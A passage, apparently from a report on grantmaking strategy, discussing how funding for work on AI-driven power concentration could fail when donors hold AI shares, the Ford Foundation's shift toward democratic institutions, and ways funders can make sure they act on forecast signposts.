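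Interventions can also fail together because their money comes from the same source. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. If much of the money for audits, tools and legislatures came from AI shares, a fall in their price could cut all three budgets at once. Donors might also hesitate to pay for work that would make their own shares less valuable. Even grantees working on different subjects may therefore need a donor from outside the industry.

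Working courts and elections are another shared requirement. Pollard (2026), in *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers, will throw more weight behind democracy*, quotes the foundation's president, Heather Gerken, as saying that its other projects "fall apart" without them. Much of the work on AI-driven power concentration also depends on courts and elections, since audits, contracts and whistleblower laws all need someone to enforce them.

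The foundation, which has an $18 billion endowment, is now moving more of its money towards these basic institutions. Pollard reports that this is its largest change of strategy since 2015. The change came less than a year after Gerken took over, and the foundation will spend next year detailing seven new programmes. The new direction may well be right, but a funder working on AI can't wait for a new president before reconsidering its plan.

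Choosing signposts doesn't ensure that anyone will act on them. When a forecast crosses its threshold, staff can say that the survey was noisy or that their grantees need one more year, and people whose jobs depend on the current division have reason to agree. The funder can make this less likely by naming the person who must respond, setting a deadline and keeping the money for the response in a separate budget. Funding projects one year at a time can also help. The Future of Life Institute could support projects in its programme for up to three years but committed to only one year at a time, and grantees had to report on their progress before they received the next payment.
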